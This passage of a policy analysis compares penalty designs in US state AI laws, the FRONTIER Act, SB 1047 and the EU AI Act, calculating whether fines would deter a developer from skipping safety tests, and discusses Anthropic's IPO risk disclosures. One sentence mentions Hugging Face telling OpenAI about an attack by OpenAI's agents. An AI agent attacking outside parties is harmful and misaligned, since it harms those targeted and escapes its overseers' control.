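FRONTIER would protect licensed assessors from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes, except those over willful misconduct that kills or seriously injures someone. But assessors could lose their licenses if they missed a failure they should have reported. This penalty resembles the payment rule that worked best in the model by Bova and colleagues.

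### Who supports new rules

Some of the strongest proposals have come from the companies the rules would bind. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside laboratories and government power to block risky training. He also suggested that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, but he opposed a general pause.

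David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture" (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, 2026), a term for companies shaping regulation to serve their own interests. Large developers can afford evaluators and lawyers more easily than new competitors can, and a licensing queue would keep new competitors waiting while existing models stayed on sale. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a critic of the industry, has warned of a different kind of capture, in which the largest companies steer Washington toward weaker rules.

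The charge is less convincing against bills with high thresholds. A start-up that had spent less than $1 billion over three years would escape most of FRONTIER's duties, and only developers with $10 billion in spending and $5 billion in revenue would have to use the assessors. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, quotes a supporter who argued that this would let smaller companies spend their time building technology. Amodei's waiting period would also disadvantage Anthropic, because a company with a strong new model gives up the most by not using it for research. Still, a company can sincerely want a rule that also hurts its competitors, so Congress has to judge each rule by its effects.

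### The White House accord

While Congress debates these bills, the White House is relying on voluntary commitments. On September 29, 2026, AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the law firm Arnold & Porter describes in *What's In A Name?* (2026). According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Illinois's compulsory audits start a year later.

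The commitments are voluntary, so breaking them does not itself carry a fine. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) might treat a broken public promise as deceptive, but it can usually fine a company for deception only if the company later violates an FTC order. A state could also use its consumer law, as California has done against OpenAI.

On its own, the accord relies on damage to a company's reputation. That may be enough to make a company hire an auditor, because not having one would be obvious and the fee is small compared with the embarrassment. It is much less likely to make a company delay a profitable release when the auditor finds a problem. If the imaginary developer had a 30% chance of being exposed, the damage would have to exceed $200 million to deter its early release. The administration could increase the penalty for defiance by threatening to support new laws or withhold contracts,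 but a company can't know in advance how large that penalty would be or whether officials would treat its competitors the same way.

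## The same violation under each penalty design

The imaginary developer, with $20 billion in annual revenue and a $1 billion training run, can gain $60 million by skipping some tests and releasing its model eight weeks early. A smaller developer, with $600 million in annual revenue and a $100 million training run, would gain $1.8 million from the same violation if an early release is worth the same share of revenue to both.

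Leaving reputation aside, the expected fine offsets the gain from a violation if the chance of detection is at least the gain divided by the fine. A fine smaller than the gain can't offset it, even if detection is certain. The table assumes that a court counts one violation, or 30 days of violation where the fine is daily, and imposes the maximum fine.

| Design | Ceiling, large developer | Detection probability needed | Ceiling, smaller developer | Detection probability needed |
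| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California (SB 53) | $1 million | Never enough | $1 million | Never enough |
| New York and Illinois, first violation | $1 million | Never enough | $1 million | Never enough |
| New York and Illinois, later violation | $3 million | Never enough | $3 million | 0.6 |
| SB 1047, first violation | $100 million | 0.6 | $10 million | 0.18 |
| SB 1047, later violation | $300 million | 0.2 | $30 million | 0.06 |
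| EU AI Act | $600 million | 0.1 | $18 million | 0.1 |
| $1 million a day for 30 days | $30 million | Never enough | $30 million | 0.06 |

At a detection probability of 0.3, only the AI Act and SB 1047's ceiling for later violations would deter the large developer. The daily fine would not deter the large developer, but it is nearly 17 times the smaller developer's gain.

The smaller developer's results depend heavily on the size of that gain. A young company might win its first large customers or its next round of funding by being early. If it gained $6 million, the AI Act's penalty would deter it only if the probability of detection were at least 0.33, and New York's $3 million maximum penalty would not deter it even if detection were certain.

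Regulators also rarely impose the maximum. The five largest fines under European data protection law were between 3% and 27% of their ceilings. At the same shares of the AI Act's ceiling, the large developer would pay between $18 million and $162 million. Even the higher fine would deter it only if the probability of detection were above 0.37.

### Violations the fines would miss

Several of these designs might not punish the skipped tests. The three state laws punish a skipped test only if the developer had promised it or misled people about it. The July text of the FRONTIER Act, the source of the $1 million daily maximum, has the same gap. That bill would also probably not cover the smaller developer, since most of its duties apply only to developers that spend at least $1 billion on AI over three years.

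SB 1047 would have allowed a fine only if the violation caused harm or posed an imminent threat. It would also have covered the smaller developer's model only if training cost more than $100 million. The AI Act covers the violation most directly, because it requires developers to evaluate models with systemic risk, whether or not they promised to.

California's consumer law sets no fixed limit on the total penalty, so the table has no figure for it. At $2,500 per violation and a detection probability of 0.3, the state would have to prove 80,000 violations to deter the large developer and 2,400 to deter the smaller one. A court could plausibly reach those numbers by counting each misled customer as a violation, but not by counting each skipped test.

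The EPA's method starts with what the company gained from the violation, so in principle it suits companies of any size. But pollution statutes cap the penalty. Under the Clean Air Act's daily maximum, a 30-day violation carries a penalty of at most about $3.7 million, so the agency would have to prove 17 such violations to take back a $60 million gain.

### How much reputation would have to add

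Where the fine is too low, the developer's loss of reputation has to make up the difference. The loss must exceed G/p − F, the gain divided by the detection probability, minus the fine. For the large developer, this comes to:

| Fine | Detection 0.1 | Detection 0.3 | Detection 0.6 | Detection 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $1 million | $599 million | $199 million | $99 million | $66 million |
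| $3 million | $597 million | $197 million | $97 million | $64 million |
| $30 million | $570 million | $170 million | $70 million | $37 million |

Tripling California's maximum penalty would reduce the necessary loss by $2 million, while doubling the detection probability from 0.3 to 0.6 would reduce it by $100 million. At a detection probability of 0.3, the smaller developer's loss would have to exceed $5 million under California's law and $3 million for a later violation in New York or Illinois.

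Such a loss could occur if a large customer stopped buying for a time. Anthropic's five largest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*. If the imaginary developer relied as heavily on its five largest customers, each would bring in an average of about $1 billion a year. Losing one for ten weeks would cost the developer about $192 million in sales, close to the $199 million needed in California at a detection probability of 0.3. The lost profit would be smaller, because the developer would also need less computing power, so the customer might have to stay away much longer.

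### OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures

OpenAI and Anthropic are both now larger than the imaginary developer. In the three months to September, OpenAI's quarterly revenue reached $10 billion for the first time (The Straits Times, *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, 2026). Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the same quarter (Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026).

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
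| --- | --- | --- |
| Annual revenue at the third-quarter pace | $40 billion | $67 billion |
| Time needed to earn $1 million | 13 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Time needed to earn $3 million | 40 minutes | 24 minutes |
| Time needed to earn $30 million | 6.6 hours | 3.9 hours |
| AI Act ceiling at that pace | $1.2 billion | $2 billion |

OpenAI's ceiling would be $1.5 billion at the $50 billion annual revenue pace that EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports. The choice of year matters more for Anthropic, whose revenue rose from $1.2 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. The AI Act doesn't specify which year's revenue to use, and Anthropic's ceiling could be many times higher under one year than another.

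If an eight-week head start is worth 0.3% of annual revenue to these companies too, OpenAI would gain $120 million and Anthropic about $200 million. The AI Act's maximum fine rises in proportion to the gain, so the detection probability needed to deter the violation stays at 0.1. The state maximums don't rise with the gain, so deterrence depends more on reputational loss. Under California's law, with a detection probability of 0.3, that loss would have to be about $400 million for OpenAI and $670 million for Anthropic.

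Either company could pay the AI Act's maximum. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's cash at $131 billion. OpenAI is on track to burn $45 billion in 2026, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026), so a $1.2 billion fine would equal about ten days of that spending. But a maximum fine would slightly exceed Anthropic's adjusted operating profit for the third quarter, which was about $1.8 billion, or 11% of revenue.

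SB 1047's formula is harder to apply because it depends on the cost of the computing used to train a single model. Cash burn can't be used in place of that cost because it also includes salaries and the cost of serving customers, and subtracts what customers pay. SB 1047's ceiling of 10% of the computing cost would exceed a ceiling of 3% of revenue only if one training run cost more than 30% of annual revenue, which is $12 billion for OpenAI and $20 billion for Anthropic.

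Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic's revenue now exceeds its computing costs, so a $20 billion training run would use a very large part of its computing budget. The AI Act's ceiling is therefore probably higher for a first violation. For later violations, SB 1047's ceiling would be higher if a run cost more than 10% of the developer's revenue, which is $4 billion for OpenAI and $6.7 billion for Anthropic.

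### What Anthropic told investors

In October 2026 Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company must publish before first selling stock to the public. About 94 of its roughly 300 pages describe risks to the business. Several of the regulatory risks would not appear in a table of maximum fines.

Anthropic's IPO filing warns that the company's political engagement could expose it to "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (quoted in Lansing, 2026, *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*). *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays press reports that the company expects it might face enforcement that similar competitors would not. The article also lists investigations, worse treatment in government contracts and the return of export controls as possible consequences.

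Under selective enforcement, the same fine could deter one company but not another. Suppose regulators catch 40% of an unpopular developer's violations and 20% of a favored competitor's. A $200 million fine then costs the unpopular developer an average of $80 million per violation and the competitor $40 million. If either could gain $60 million by breaking the law, the fine would deter only the unpopular developer. But if that developer also has a 12% chance of being fined the same amount when it obeys the law, complying lowers its expected fine by only $56 million. That is less than the $60 million gain, so the fine no longer deters it either.

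The filing also warns that any safety controversy, real or perceived, could be "significantly damaging" to the company. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports a warning that the company's dispute with the Pentagon could lead customers to delay purchases or demand more protection in their contracts, no matter how the litigation ends. The state laws rely on losses like these, which exposure alone can cause, to supplement their small fines.

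Companies list risks broadly in such documents, partly to protect themselves if shareholders later sue, so a warning doesn't show how much managers worry about the risk. Still, Anthropic told investors that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. If so, requiring developers to carry insurance, as Gabriel Weil has proposed, could not guarantee that victims of the worst disasters would be paid.

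### A compliant developer fined by mistake

Suppose neither developer has broken the law, but each still has a 2% chance of receiving the maximum fine. A lawful project is then not worth the risk if its value is less than the expected cost, which is 2% of that developer's maximum fine.

| Design | Ceiling as a share of revenue, large developer | Expected cost | Ceiling as a share of revenue, smaller developer | Expected cost |
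| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California | 0.005% | $20,000 | 0.17% | $20,000 |
| New York and Illinois, later violation | 0.015% | $60,000 | 0.5% | $60,000 |
| SB 1047, first violation | 0.5% | $2 million | 1.7% | $200,000 |
| SB 1047, later violation | 1.5% | $6 million | 5% | $600,000 |
| EU AI Act | 3% | $12 million | 3% | $360,000 |
| $1 million a day for 30 days | 0.15% | $600,000 | 5% | $600,000 |

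The daily fine and SB 1047's ceiling for later violations threaten the smaller developer most. The daily fine also treats the two companies most unequally, apart from the states' fixed ceilings, which are too low to matter much. The AI Act costs the large developer the most but takes the same share of revenue from both.

A 2% chance of a mistaken fine is probably too high for the AI Act and SB 1047, because their extra conditions for a fine make mistakes less likely. If the chance under the AI Act were 0.5%, the expected cost would fall to $3 million for the large developer and $90,000 for the smaller one.

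For a start-up with $10 million in revenue, whether a law applies matters more than the size of the fine. The start-up is exempt from the main state fines, but the AI Act's maximum fine of €15 million exceeds its annual revenue. Under the Hawley and Blumenthal bill, 30 days of violation would cost it at least $30 million.

Anthropic has argued for limiting safety requirements to established frontier developers to avoid burdening start-ups. A revenue threshold is an easy way to do this, but it can also cover organizations that aren't AI companies, such as the many large universities that take in more than $500 million a year. According to Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, New York exempts accredited universities engaged in academic research, but California doesn't. The difference would matter only if a university trained a frontier model, which few could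 afford.

Mistaken withdrawals would cost developers more than mistaken fines. If all of a developer's sales depend on one model, a 2% chance of losing a month's sales has an expected cost of $33 million for the large developer and $1 million for the smaller one, more than any fine in the table. The smaller company is also less likely to have another model to sell in the meantime.

### Where the cases agree and differ

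The designs differ most in what they base the penalty on. The state laws use a fixed sum, SB 1047 used computing cost, and the AI Act and European data protection law use turnover. California's consumer law multiplies a small sum by the number of violations. Only the EPA calculates what the company gained from the violation. Of the measures in the AI laws, turnover best approximates that gain for a company that mainly sells AI, because the value of an early release tends to grow with sales.

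What triggers a penalty can matter more than its size. A fine of up to $300 million does little to deter a developer from skipping a test if it applies only after an accident that will probably never happen. Some proposals to block releases have a similar limit. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026) reports that Anthropic's draft bill would let the government block a release only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. That condition makes it harder to misuse the power for political ends. But the only evidence of such a risk may come from tests that the developer skipped, so a law that gives the government this power also has to require testing.

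All of these systems rely partly on companies' own reports to detect violations, and outsiders repeatedly supplied what the companies had missed or left out. Hugging Face told OpenAI about the attack by its agents, another government agency told California's DMV that a Cruise car had dragged a pedestrian, and anyone could see whether a French website had a reject button. Outsiders can't see when a laboratory skips tests, so audits and model evaluations are more valuable there than higher fines.

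The EPA offers a stated discount for self-reporting, while the frontier AI laws require incident reports without promising leniency for developers that admit a violation. In its filing, Anthropic complains that regulators have used its disclosures as grounds for "heightened scrutiny or more stringent requirements" than less transparent competitors face. By contrast, polluters that used the EPA's Audit Policy were later inspected less. A company's complaint about its own regulators is weak evidence, and closer attention to a disclosed danger is often justified. But if disclosure regularly brings more scrutiny than silence, a discount on a $1 million fine won't persuade many developers to report violations.

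Orders and suspensions outweighed fines whenever they affected a company's main business. Cruise, for example, lost far more from its suspension than from its fines. A month without sales would cost the large imaginary developer $1.7 billion, so a 4% chance of detection would be enough to offset the $60 million gain. Roytburg (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem*, treated the government's power to shut Anthropic down as a problem for its stock offering. The state AI laws do not require a permit that could be suspended, but New York's lets the attorney general seek a court order, which SB 53's penalty clause does not.

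*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers be required to register frontier models with the government before release, and that other companies be allowed to use only registered models. Blocking unregistered models this way would need neither a suspension nor a lawsuit. Fines based on turnover would be a secondary measure. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue passes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so those three companies could block much of an unregistered model's sales by checking the register. The large developer would lose its $60 million gain in little more than a day without sales.

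The proposal would be less effective against skipped tests. Registration would include the results of any evaluations the developer had run, but the proposal would set no mandatory safety standards. A developer could skip a test, register its model truthfully, and start selling it.
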